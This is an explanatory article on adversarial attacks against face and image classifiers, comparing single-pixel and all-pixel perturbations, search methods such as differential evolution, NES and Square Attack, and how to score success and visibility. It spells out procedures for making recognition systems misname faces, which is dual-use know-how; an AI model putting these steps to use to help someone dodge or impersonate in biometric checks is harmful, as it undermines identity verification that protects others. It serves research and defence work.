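# Single-pixel and all-pixel attacks on face classifiers, and what people can see of them

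## What is being changed, and how is the damage measured?

A face classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and returns a name from a list of people it has learned to tell apart. Small, deliberate changes to the photograph's pixel values can make the program return the wrong name, or the right name with much less certainty. The set of changes is called a perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A single-pixel attack changes one pixel, usually by a large amount, while an all-pixel attack changes every pixel, each within a chosen range. In *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks in Facial Recognition Domain*, Alparslan, Alparslan and colleagues (2020) tried both attacks on the same 38 faces, so the two can be compared directly.

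NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early attacks of this kind to 1988 and to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they changed an image network's answer with perturbations too faint to see. Stronger attacks have since broken many of the proposed defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) revisits the problem for convolutional networks, which most current face recognition uses.

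### The photograph as a grid of numbers

A greyscale image is a grid of whole numbers, one for each pixel, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. The face images that Alparslan and colleagues attacked are 168 by 192 pixels, so each consists of 32,256 numbers. A colour image usually has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

To perturb the image, the attacker adds to or subtracts from these numbers. Adding 128 to a pixel at 72 raises it to 200 and turns it from dark grey to light grey. Adding 128 to a pixel at 200 would give 328, which is outside the range. Such values are usually clipped, which means they are set to the nearest end of the range, here 255, so the pixel changes by only 55.

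Papers use different scales for pixel values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 128 on the 0 to 255 scale is a change of about 0.5 on theirs. All pixel values below are on the 0 to 255 scale.

### From pixels to a name

The classifier computes a raw score for every person on its list and then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If the list has n people and person i has the raw score zᵢ, the probability for that person is

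pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. The classifier returns the name with the highest probability. Confidence is the probability assigned to a given person. Below, that person is the one actually in the picture unless another is named.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, any probability the true person loses goes to other people on the list. There is no "none of these" option, so the classifier gives even a stranger's photograph the name of someone on the list.

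Much of face recognition works differently. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, separate identification, which compares one face with many, from verification, which asks whether two photographs show the same person. NIST gives unlocking a phone and checking a passport as everyday cases of verification. A verification system needs no list of names. Its network turns each photograph into an embedding, a long row of numbers that summarises the face, and the system measures how far apart the two embeddings lie. A common measure, which Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, also use, is the cosine distance between embeddings a and b:

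distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The system registers a match if the distance is within a threshold. According to NIST's training material on biometrics, the system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users.

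Embeddings now dominate identification too, according to *DiffMI* (2025), partly because an operator can enrol a new person without retraining the network. In an October 2025 report, NPL, the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes a search with a threshold, where a reference photograph joins the list of candidates only if it is similar enough to the submitted face. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) treat the fixed-list classifier as a special case of a more general search, in which the person may be missing from the database.

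An attack on a classifier with a fixed list of people succeeds when another person's probability rises above the true person's. In a verification system, the attack has to move the distance between two embeddings across a threshold, and a percentage fall in confidence has no direct equivalent.

### What the attacker can see and wants to achieve

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can use them to compute gradients. The gradients show, for every pixel, whether a small increase or a small decrease would push the classifier further towards error. A black-box attack uses neither the weights nor the gradients, but the term covers very different situations.

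- With access to scores, the attacker submits an altered image, reads the confidence, changes the image again and compares. Each submission is a query.
- With access to labels only, the attacker sees the name and nothing else. If a change lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 and the name stays the same, the attacker learns nothing about the fall.
- With no output at all, the attacker has to fix the perturbation in advance. One method is to build it against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

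NIST calls attacks with access to scores "score-based" and attacks with access to labels "decision-based", and says recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the black-box attacker more narrowly, as someone who works on other models and relies on the attack transferring to the target. This leaves out attackers who send the target thousands of queries.

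The two attacks on the 38 faces differ in how much they rely on the classifier's output. To pick a pixel, Alparslan and colleagues had to read the classifier's confidence after every trial change. Their all-pixel attack needs no output once the attacker knows how large a change to make. But they chose their ranges after trying increasing amounts on the same classifier they later attacked, so the claim that this attack assumes nothing about the classifier is slightly overstated.

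An attack can also be untargeted, which means it succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong name, or targeted, which means it succeeds only if the classifier returns one particular wrong name. For faces, *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) matches untargeted attacks to dodging, where someone avoids recognition, and targeted attacks to impersonation, where someone passes for a specific other person. Dodging is easier because, on a list of 38 people, any of 37 wrong names counts as a success, compared with only one for impersonation. Success rates for the two therefore shouldn't be compared directly. All the attacks in the 38-face experiment were untargeted.

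### How large is the change?

Researchers usually describe the size of a perturbation with one of three measures, known as norms. Write dᵢ for the change to pixel i, that is, its new value minus its old one. Then:

L0 = the number of pixels for which dᵢ is not 0

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²), where n is now the number of pixels

L-infinity = the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

An image of four pixels might have the values 72, 90, 110 and 150. A single-pixel attack that raises the first pixel by 128 changes them to 200, 90, 110 and 150. An all-pixel attack that raises every pixel by 45 changes them to 117, 135, 155 and 195.

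| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel changed by 128 | 1 | √(128²) = 128 | 128 |
| All four pixels changed by 45 | 4 | √(4 × 45²) = √8,100 = 90 | 45 |

The single-pixel attack is smaller by L0, and the all-pixel attack is smaller by L-infinity. By L2, the single-pixel attack is smaller at realistic image sizes, because the L2 of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed. Changing every pixel by 45 gives a larger L2 than changing one pixel by 128 once the image has nine pixels. On a face image of 32,256 pixels, the all-pixel change has an L2 of about 8,080, which is about 63 times that of the single-pixel change.

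Alparslan and colleagues call their all-pixel attacks "L2 attacks" and write, for instance, that L2 lies between 30 and 60, but those figures are the range of change for each pixel. The L2 norm as defined above would be between about 5,400 and 10,800 for that attack, before any clipping. The per-pixel range is closer to what L-infinity measures, which could not exceed 60 here.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms ignore whether a pixel gets brighter or darker. Raising all four pixels by 45 brightens the image evenly, while raising two and lowering the other two by 45 adds contrast or grain, but all three norms are the same in both cases. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks around all three, concede that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

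### How much damage has it done?

There are two common ways to score an attack on a fixed-list classifier, and they can diverge widely. Confidence reduction is the fall in confidence for the true person, as a percentage of its starting value:

confidence reduction = 100 × (confidence before − confidence after) / confidence before

(The formula printed by Alparslan and colleagues has a multiplication sign where the minus sign should stand, but their description in words makes the meaning clear.) Misclassification rate is the share of attacked images that get a wrong name:

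misclassification rate = 100 × images given a wrong name / images attacked

Suppose a classifier is trained to identify three people, Ana, Ben and Carla. Given an unaltered photograph of Ana, it assigns a confidence of 0.90 to Ana, 0.06 to Ben and 0.04 to Carla. After an attack, the figures are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The confidence for Ana has dropped by 60%, and the classifier is close to guessing. It still returns "Ana" because 0.36 is the highest figure, so the photograph does not raise the misclassification rate.

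How far confidence in the true person can fall before the classifier names someone else depends on the number of people on the list and the strongest rival's probability. Above 0.5, the name is always correct because nobody else can have a higher probability. On a list of n people, the name must be wrong below 1/n, because someone else must then have more than 1/n. For 38 people, that limit is about 0.026. Between the two limits, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If it is spread thinly over the other 37 people, the true person can still rank first with a very low probability. In one example from Alparslan and colleagues, an attack reduced confidence from 0.625 to 0.344, a 45% drop, without changing the name. A heavier attack reduced it to 0.0423 and changed the name.

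A small drop in confidence can also change the name the classifier gives. If Ana starts at 0.45 and Ben at 0.43, Ana's score only has to fall by a few hundredths for Ben to come out on top. The average confidence reduction is therefore only a rough guide to how many names have changed, and the misclassification rate is the first figure to check when judging whether an attack works as a disguise. Confidence reduction is more useful for seeing whether a weak attack has had any effect.

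### What can people still see?

Noticeability is whether a viewer can tell that someone has altered the image, and identifiability is whether they can tell whose face it is. Writing on adversarial examples often uses words like "imperceptible" without separating the two, but a viewer can see the grain added to a portrait and still recognise the sitter.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) draw much the same distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, based on what an attacker is allowed to do. An "indistinguishable" perturbation must be undetectable next to the original, while a "content-preserving" one can be as obvious as the attacker likes, provided that the picture still clearly shows the same person. Their example of the looser rule is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate has to get past software that detects copyrighted video, but viewers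 will tolerate odd cropping or a strange border as long as they can follow the fight.

Whether a change is noticeable and whether the face is still identifiable depend on the viewer as well as the image. Someone with the original alongside may spot a change that someone who sees only the altered copy would miss, and nobody can name a face they have never seen, altered or not. A claim that a perturbed face is "still identifiable" is therefore incomplete without details of who was looking and what they had to compare it with. Alparslan and colleagues say that their most heavily altered faces were noticeably changed but still clearly recognisable, but they report no test with viewers.

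Which property matters depends on the use. Someone trying to get a doctored passport photograph past a border officer needs the change to go unnoticed. A person who posts holiday pictures and doesn't want software to identify them mainly needs friends to recognise their face, and may not mind a visible effect if it looks good. Lagogiannis and colleagues built visible, Instagram-style filters on that principle, and the 630 participants in their study found them more acceptable than earlier protective filters designed to be subtle.

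A larger perturbation generally lowers the classifier's confidence further and produces more wrong names, but it is also easier to see, and at some size people can no longer recognise the face either. A single-pixel attack on a full-size portrait leaves 32,255 of the 32,256 pixels untouched, so it is very unlikely to stop people recognising the face, but it is hard to make the classifier change the name at all. An all-pixel attack has to change the name while leaving the face recognisable to a friend.

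## How does a single-pixel attack find its pixel?

Anyone attempting a single-pixel attack has to choose a pixel and decide what value to give it. In an untargeted attack, the best choice is the one that leaves the classifier with the lowest confidence in the true person. If x(i, v) is the photograph with pixel i set to the new value v, the task is to

minimise p_true(x(i, v)) over all positions i and all values v

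Each candidate image differs from the original in only one pixel, so its L0 distance is 1, and that pixel can take any value on the scale. In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability that the classifier assigns to one chosen wrong name.

A greyscale face image of 168 by 192 pixels has 32,256 positions, and each pixel can take 255 values other than its own. That makes 32,256 × 255 = 8,225,280 possible single-pixel attacks. A colour pixel has about 16.8 million possible values (256³), so even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has about 17 billion possible attacks, roughly 2,000 times as many as the greyscale face image. An attacker with access to scores needs one query for each attack they try, so the practical problem is choosing which to try next.

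### Exhaustive search and random trials

The simplest method is to try every option. At 100 queries a second, the 8.2 million options for one face would take about 23 hours. Smaller pictures take much less time. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, at 28 by 28 grey pixels, has only 199,920 options. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel search on MNIST, using graphics processors, that found over 99% of the attacks in about a tenth of the time a full search takes. Such shortcuts are possible because the pixels and values that work tend to be next to each other, so a search can skip many options and still test at least one in most clusters.

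Of the methods here, only a full exhaustive search can show that no single-pixel attack exists for a given image and classifier. The other methods can miss an attack, so their success rates are minimums for the share of images that can be attacked. The rate from the 38-face experiment is also a minimum, because its search covered only 56 pixels.

Random trials work better than one might expect. If a share q of all options would change the name, the chance that N random trials include at least one of them is

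1 − (1 − q)^N

The chance that 100 random trials include at least one that works is about 63% if one option in 100 works, and about 1% if one in 10,000 does.

In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used random search as the control for their own method. They attacked three networks that sort CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Setting random pixels to random colours produced a wrong class for 49.7% of images on the All Convolutional Network, 41.7% on Network in Network and 15.6% on VGG16. The number of trials per image is unclear, because Su and colleagues describe 100 but also write that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. They conclude that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" on the first two networks, which is better supported if each image got only 100 trials.

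### Greedy local search

Random search doesn't use earlier results. In a greedy search, the attacker keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most and continues from there. In a local version, the attacker looks for the next change near the current one. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published a black-box attack of this type in 2017. According to Su and colleagues, it used one-pixel changes only as a starting point, and the finished attack altered about 30 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

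Greedy search can stop too early. Suppose changing a pixel on the cheek lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 and no neighbouring pixel does better. The search ends there, even if a pixel at the corner of the eye would have lowered confidence to 0.40. An attacker who can change 30 pixels can recover from a poor first choice, because later changes add to its effect. A single-pixel attacker can't make later changes, so the search has to find a good position among all the pixels in the image.

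### Differential evolution

Su and colleagues reduced this risk by working on 400 guesses at once. They used differential evolution, a general optimisation method that needs only a score for each guess and no gradients. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values.

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Every position is equally likely, and the colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128 with a standard deviation of 127.
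2. Create 400 new candidates, or children. For each one, pick three existing candidates a, b and c at random and compute child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).
3. Query the classifier with each child, and compare the child with the candidate in the same place on the list (its "father"). Keep whichever scores better.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early if the score passes a set threshold.

(The formula in the paper has a plus sign between b and c. The standard rule subtracts, which is where the "differential" in the name comes from.)

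For example, take these three candidates:

- a = (10, 12, 200, 180, 40)
- b = (14, 20, 250, 100, 60)
- c = (8, 16, 210, 140, 20)

The difference b − c is (6, 4, 40, −40, 40), and half of it is (3, 2, 20, −20, 20). Adding that to a gives the child (13, 14, 220, 160, 60), a slightly different colour at a pixel three columns and two rows away.

The candidates start scattered over the image, so the differences between them are large and their children land far apart. As the survivors gather around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child competes only with its own father, which keeps one good early candidate from taking over the list.

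The score that guides the search depends on the attack's goal. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Su and colleagues minimised the classifier's confidence in the true class and stopped once it fell below 5%. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they ran a separate targeted search for each of the nine wrong classes, stopping if the target's probability passed 50%. They counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine searches worked.

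They calculate the number of queries by multiplying the number of candidates by the number of rounds, so a full run takes 40,000 queries. The average was between 12,400 and 25,600 queries (31 to 64 rounds), depending on the network. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Someone who actually ran nine searches per image could need several times the average.

### How often is one pixel enough?

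Su and colleagues used two versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, the original and one from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. For ImageNet, they resized the images to 227 by 227 pixels and attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The table shows their results for untargeted one-pixel attacks.

| Images | Network | Given a wrong class | Average confidence in the wrong class | Average queries |
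| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 79.4% | 16,000 |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 72.9% | 75.0% | 12,400 |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 63.5% | 65.3% | 20,000 |
| Original CIFAR-10 | All Convolutional Network | 22.6% | 56.6% | not given |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 35.2% | 60.1% | not given |
| Original CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 31.4% | 53.6% | not given |
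| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% | 22.9% | 25,600 |

On the Kaggle images, differential evolution beat random search by 19 percentage points on the All Convolutional Network and by 48 on VGG16, where random search rarely worked. Its changes to the pixel were large, averaging 123 to 158 per colour channel on the 0 to 255 scale across the four networks.

Attacks succeeded much more often when they changed a few pixels instead of one. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels raised the success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.7% to 86.5%, and changing five raised it on Network in Network from 72.9% to 86.3%. Because the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, they don't show whether a fourth and fifth pixel add anything.

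Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, were much harder. Changing one pixel succeeded in 17% to 23% of attempts on the Kaggle images but only 4% to 6% on the original ones, where the search was also smaller (300 candidates and 50 rounds). Success depended heavily on the pair of classes. The networks could fairly easily be made to label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. None of these networks classified faces, but if faces behave the same way, impersonating a lookalike would be easier than impersonating someone chosen at random.

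The ImageNet result is probably the closer guide for a portrait, because the 168 by 192 face image has 31.5 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 thumbnail but only about 63% as many as an ImageNet picture. Even so, 16% is a rough guide at best. Su and colleagues kept the same query limit for ImageNet although it has 50 times as many positions to search, so a longer search might have found more attacks. However, AlexNet classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and a classifier that often makes low-confidence predictions is easier to push into an error.

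### Why do the two CIFAR-10 results differ?

The attack succeeded between a third and half as often on the original CIFAR-10 images as on the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues attribute this mainly to the original images having less noise, which lets the networks classify them more accurately and with higher confidence. The attack therefore has to shift the networks' outputs further to change the classification.

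They attacked only correctly classified images from the original collection, but every image in their Kaggle sample, including those the network had misclassified. For the Kaggle images, they treated the network's prediction as the true class. A network often has low confidence in its wrong predictions, which makes them easier to change.

The second difference cannot explain most of the gap. The All Convolutional Network classified 86.9% of unaltered images correctly, so it would have misclassified about 13% of the sample before any attack. Even if the attack worked on all of those, it must also have worked on about 64% of the rest to reach 68.7% overall. The same calculation gives 69% for Network in Network and 57% for VGG16. All three rates are far above the results on the original images.

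Noise could plausibly explain the remaining difference, but Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, so they did not isolate its effect. The nine-search method does not explain the difference, because when they calculated untargeted success on the original images from both targeted searches and a direct untargeted search, the results differed by no more than about three percentage points. For a classifier that is confident and usually right, 22.6% to 35.2% is the more relevant range.

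Other figures for the same attack circulate because the paper changed between versions. In an earlier version, Su and colleagues reported success rates of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure came from 600 validation images, and AlexNet's average confidence in the winning wrong class was only 5.5%, so it barely favored any class. For the final version, they attacked 150 test images, which they converted from JPEG to a lossless format before resizing, and the ImageNet rate fell to 16.0%. They caution that cropping or resizing an image can affect the result. In their account of the attack's origins, Morshed and colleagues quote 68% for CIFAR-10 and 16% for ImageNet but omit the lower CIFAR-10 range.

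### How can one pixel affect the whole network?

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes one output at each position. The outputs form a new grid, the feature map, which the next layer processes in the same way. One changed pixel falls under the 3 by 3 grid at nine positions, so it can alter nine outputs. The altered block can grow to 5 by 5 in the next layer, 7 by 7 in the one after that, and (2L + 1) by (2L + 1) after L layers. In a 32 by 32 image, a pixel at the centre could reach every output after 16 layers. Most networks need fewer layers because they also shrink the feature maps.

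This shows how far a change can reach but not how strong it still is when it arrives. To measure that, Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, introduced propagation maps. They run the original and the altered image through the same network and subtract one set of feature maps from the other. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own feature map, so for layer i they take the largest difference over all filters k:

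PMᵢ = max over k of (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv)

Here FM is the feature map for the original image, and FM^adv is the feature map for the altered image. A second version of the map averages over the filters instead.

They applied this to ResNet, a much deeper network, with CIFAR-10 images. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map, with differences nearly as large as the largest values in the original map.

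In one failed attack, the effect faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer, as one would expect. Other failed attacks looked much like successful ones. In one, the change spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and cut confidence from 99% to 52%, but the network still correctly classified the image as a horse. In another, the change spread widely but lowered confidence by only one percentage point. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were very similar, except that the failed pixels tended to lie further from the centre of the image. Propagation maps therefore help explain how one pixel can affect the classification, but they are a poor way to predict which pixels will make an attack succeed.

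Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters by applying the change from each successful attack to a different pixel. On ResNet, the change worked 3.1% of the time at a random pixel and 31.3% of the time at one of the eight adjacent pixels. On LeNet, a much simpler network, it worked 4.9% and 33.1% of the time.

They argue from this that the weak spot is a receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds a given output, rather than an individual pixel. The tenfold difference on ResNet supports this argument and fits the clusters that make a partial exhaustive search worthwhile. But attacks on about two thirds of the neighbouring pixels failed, so the exact position still matters a good deal.

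### Newer attacks

Much of the later work on single-pixel attacks has focused on reducing time and queries. Morshed and colleagues describe several examples. OPPSLA (2023) generates short programs that direct the search and needs about a third of the queries of differential evolution. RISOPA (2024) runs up to 57 times faster, but it requires partial access to the model, so it is not fully black-box. OPA4HR, designed for high-resolution images, cuts queries by about half. These figures come from different networks and datasets, and Morshed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the methods.

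Other researchers have relaxed the one-pixel limit. A sparse attack changes a small share of the pixels, from a handful to a few hundred. Sparse-RS (2022), short for sparse random search, is one black-box example. A more recent one, *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), returns to greedy search but uses a second model to choose which pixels to try.

The attacker first computes gradients on this substitute model and ranks the pixels by how much they affect its output. Then they work down the ranking on the real target. At each pixel, they try raising or lowering each of red, green and blue by the maximum allowed amount, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations and takes eight queries. They keep the best combination if it brings the target closer to an error, and otherwise leave the pixel alone. The attack ends as soon as the target returns a wrong class. Testing only the extremes saves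 queries and loses little, according to Wang and colleagues, who found that about 70% of the changes in 1,000 examples from a strong existing attack were already at the limit.

The table compares GreedyPixel with BruSLe (2024), a sparse attack that changes a fixed number of pixels. In these results, there is no limit on how much a pixel can change.

| Target | BruSLe: pixels changed | BruSLe: success | BruSLe: average queries | GreedyPixel: success | GreedyPixel: average queries |
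| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 367 | 100% | 318 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 50 | 99.3% | 391 | 99.9% | 477 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 98.0% | 913 | 99.9% | 980 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 50 | 98.6% | 1,509 | 100% | 1,620 |

At eight queries per pixel, GreedyPixel changed on average no more than about 40 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and about 200 in an ImageNet image on the vision transformer. Both attacks need far less computation and are far more reliable than differential evolution with one pixel, but they can change many more pixels, so their results aren't evidence that single-pixel attacks have improved as much.

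GreedyPixel still relies on large changes to each pixel. When Wang and colleagues limited each change to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and allowed 20,000 queries, its success rate fell to 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 37.8% on the vision transformer. They also tested the attack without that limit on two commercial image services, Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition. With at most 50 changed pixels and 400 queries, confidence in the correct class fell, sometimes to zero. They present these results as individual examples and give no success rate.

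### What about vision transformers and faces?

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a row of numbers and then combines information across the patches. In the model that Wang and colleagues attacked, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so a changed pixel is one of 256 in its patch. This might weaken the pixel's effect before it reaches other patches.

The evidence does not yet show whether dividing an image into patches protects against a one-pixel change. Morshed and colleagues searched three databases for work published between October 2017 and February 2026 and kept 32 studies, none of which measured this. Most used convolutional networks and small images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four had data that the reviewers considered highly diverse. With 50 pixels, BruSLe succeeded almost as often on the vision transformer as on the convolutional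 networks, though it needed about 65% more queries than on ResNet-50. GreedyPixel also needed about 65% more.

Morshed and colleagues also doubt that one-pixel attacks are much of a threat outside the laboratory. Most experiments feed exact pixel values straight into the network, but in practice compression, resizing or noise removal can blur or erase a single altered pixel before the network receives the image.

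There is little evidence on faces. The review rates biometrics, which includes face recognition, as highly vulnerable, but the two studies it lists for face and biometric images appear elsewhere in its tables as CIFAR-10 work, so the rating deserves little weight. The review also covers a more relevant study by Kumar and colleagues (2024), who attacked classifiers that recognise facial expressions. They restricted the search to superpixels, groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and used particle swarm optimisation, another method that improves many guesses at once. Their attacks succeeded 26% to 77% of the time, depending on the dataset, with the highest rate on JAFFE.

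Those classifiers choose among seven basic emotions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to identifying people. Two expressions on the same face may differ only around the mouth and eyes, so a single pixel there could matter more than it would in telling 38 people apart.

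## How does an all-pixel attack work?

An attacker who changes every pixel must decide whether to make each one brighter or darker, but does not need to search for which pixel to change. Even if every change is the same size, a face image of 32,256 pixels allows 2^32,256 combinations, a number with more than 9,700 digits, so nobody can try them all. The simplest methods pick a combination without using the classifier. Others search for a good one by querying the classifier, or calculate one from its weights.

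### Patterns fixed in advance

A uniform shift adds the same amount to every pixel, or subtracts it. Random noise gives each pixel its own random change, independent of its neighbours. A checkerboard perturbation alternates between adding and subtracting, so the pixels above, below and beside a brightened pixel all get darker. If a is the size of the change, the pixel in row r and column c changes by

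d(r, c) = a × (−1)^(r + c)

The table shows how these patterns change a 4 by 4 pixel patch when a is 40. Each sign in the random noise comes from a coin toss. The pattern in the last column is like the checkerboard, except that every row starts with a plus.

| Row | Original | Uniform shift | Random noise | Checkerboard | Stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72, 75, 80, 84 | 112, 115, 120, 124 | 112, 115, 40, 124 | 112, 35, 120, 44 | 112, 35, 120, 44 |
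| 2 | 74, 78, 83, 88 | 114, 118, 123, 128 | 34, 118, 123, 48 | 34, 118, 43, 128 | 114, 38, 123, 48 |
| 3 | 90, 95, 99, 104 | 130, 135, 139, 144 | 130, 55, 59, 144 | 130, 55, 139, 64 | 130, 55, 139, 64 |
| 4 | 110, 114, 120, 125 | 150, 154, 160, 165 | 70, 154, 160, 85 | 70, 154, 80, 165 | 150, 74, 160, 85 |

The uniform shift raises the average brightness by 40 without changing the difference between any two pixels. The checkerboard changes the difference between neighbours by 80 but keeps the average the same. For example, the first two pixels were 3 apart and are now 77 apart. With the random noise, nine pixels happened to get brighter and seven darker, so the average rose by 5. Over a whole face image, these changes would nearly cancel out, and the average would typically move by only about 0.2.

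Alparslan and colleagues turned to the checkerboard because uniform shifts large enough to make the classifier misidentify a face often left it too pale or too dark for people to recognise. Their final attacks combine the checkerboard with random noise. The signs alternate, but the size of each change is random within a set range, such as 30 to 60. The first pixel in the patch might rise by 52 and the next fall by 33.

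Their description doesn't specify the exact layout of the signs. A program that goes through the image row by row and flips the sign at every pixel produces a true checkerboard only if each row has an odd number of pixels. If the number is even, every row starts with the same sign, which produces the stripes in the last column. The face images are 168 by 192 pixels, both even, so the simplest program would have produced stripes.

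It is also unclear how the all-pixel attack handles values that go past the ends of the brightness scale. In the paper's single-pixel attack, values above 255 start again from 0. If the all-pixel attack does the same, a bright pixel at 240 raised by 45 ends up at about 30, a change of about 210.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can work out which pixel changes make it perform worse. The obvious way is to raise one pixel's value slightly, query the classifier, note how the scores change, and repeat for each pixel. A greyscale face image of 32,256 pixels takes 32,257 queries, one per pixel plus one for the unaltered image. These queries yield only one gradient, and an attack usually needs many.

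In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used natural evolution strategies (NES) to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. NES tests random patterns across the whole image instead of single pixels. In an untargeted attack, it works as follows.

1. Draw a random pattern u, with one number for each pixel from a bell curve centred on 0.
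2. Add a very faint copy of the pattern to the image and query the classifier. Then subtract the same copy from the image and query again.
3. Repeat with other patterns. Average all the patterns, weighting each by the difference between its two scores.
4. Move every pixel one small step in the direction that the average suggests will lower confidence in the true person. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the attacker allows, set it back to the limit.
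5. Start again from the new image, and stop as soon as the name changes.

For m patterns, the estimated gradient is

g = (1 / 2mσ) × Σ [p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

where p is the confidence in the true person and σ sets how faint the patterns are. Suppose a pattern begins 1.2, −0.5, 0.3, −0.8, and confidence is 0.899 with the pattern added and 0.901 with it subtracted. This suggests brightening the first and third pixels and darkening the second and fourth. It could be wrong about any one of them, but averaging over many patterns reduces the errors.

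Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate and changed each pixel value by about 2.6 per step, up to a total of about 13. They used ImageNet photographs and randomly chosen target classes to attack Inception v3, the network design that Alparslan and colleagues retrained on faces. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Such rough estimates are good enough because the attacker needs to get only slightly more than half the signs right. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the signs to match the true gradient and chose the rest by coin toss, so about 60% were correct. Changing each pixel value once, by about 13 in the direction of its sign, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

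The same paper introduced Bandits, which saves queries by assuming two things about the gradient. The first assumption is that the gradient changes little from step to step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Bandits therefore keeps a running estimate and corrects it with two queries per step, whereas NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. The second assumption is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for each tile of pixels. With 8-by-8 tiles, a face image has 504 unknowns instead of 32,256.

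With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, untargeted NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on average and Bandits needed 703.

### Testing changes directly

An attacker can also work without the gradient, by making a change and keeping it if it helps. SimBA, the method in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), tests one direction at a time, where a direction is a pattern of changes from a list drawn up in advance. The attacker picks a direction at random and adds a small amount of it to the image. If confidence in the true class falls, the change stays. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't help either, drops the direction for good. Each direction takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works.

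The list of directions determines whether SimBA is an all-pixel attack. In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so the attack leaves scattered sharp dots. In the other version, SimBA-DCT, each direction is a smooth wave of light and dark across the whole picture, so every step changes pixels throughout the image. Waves are also more likely to lower the classifier's confidence. On one ImageNet photograph, adding or subtracting the direction did so for 98% of the waves but only 73% of the single-pixel directions.

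Because no two directions on the list overlap, the L2 norm of the total change after T steps of size s is at most s × √T. Guo and colleagues used steps of 51, so 100 steps give an L2 norm of at most 510. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out a drawback in their paper on a rival attack, which is that no later step can undo a poor one.

That rival is Square Attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start from an image in which every pixel has already changed by the maximum amount, and then search for better signs. In the version that limits the change to each pixel, the attack has these steps:

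1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour, choose at random whether to add or subtract the maximum.
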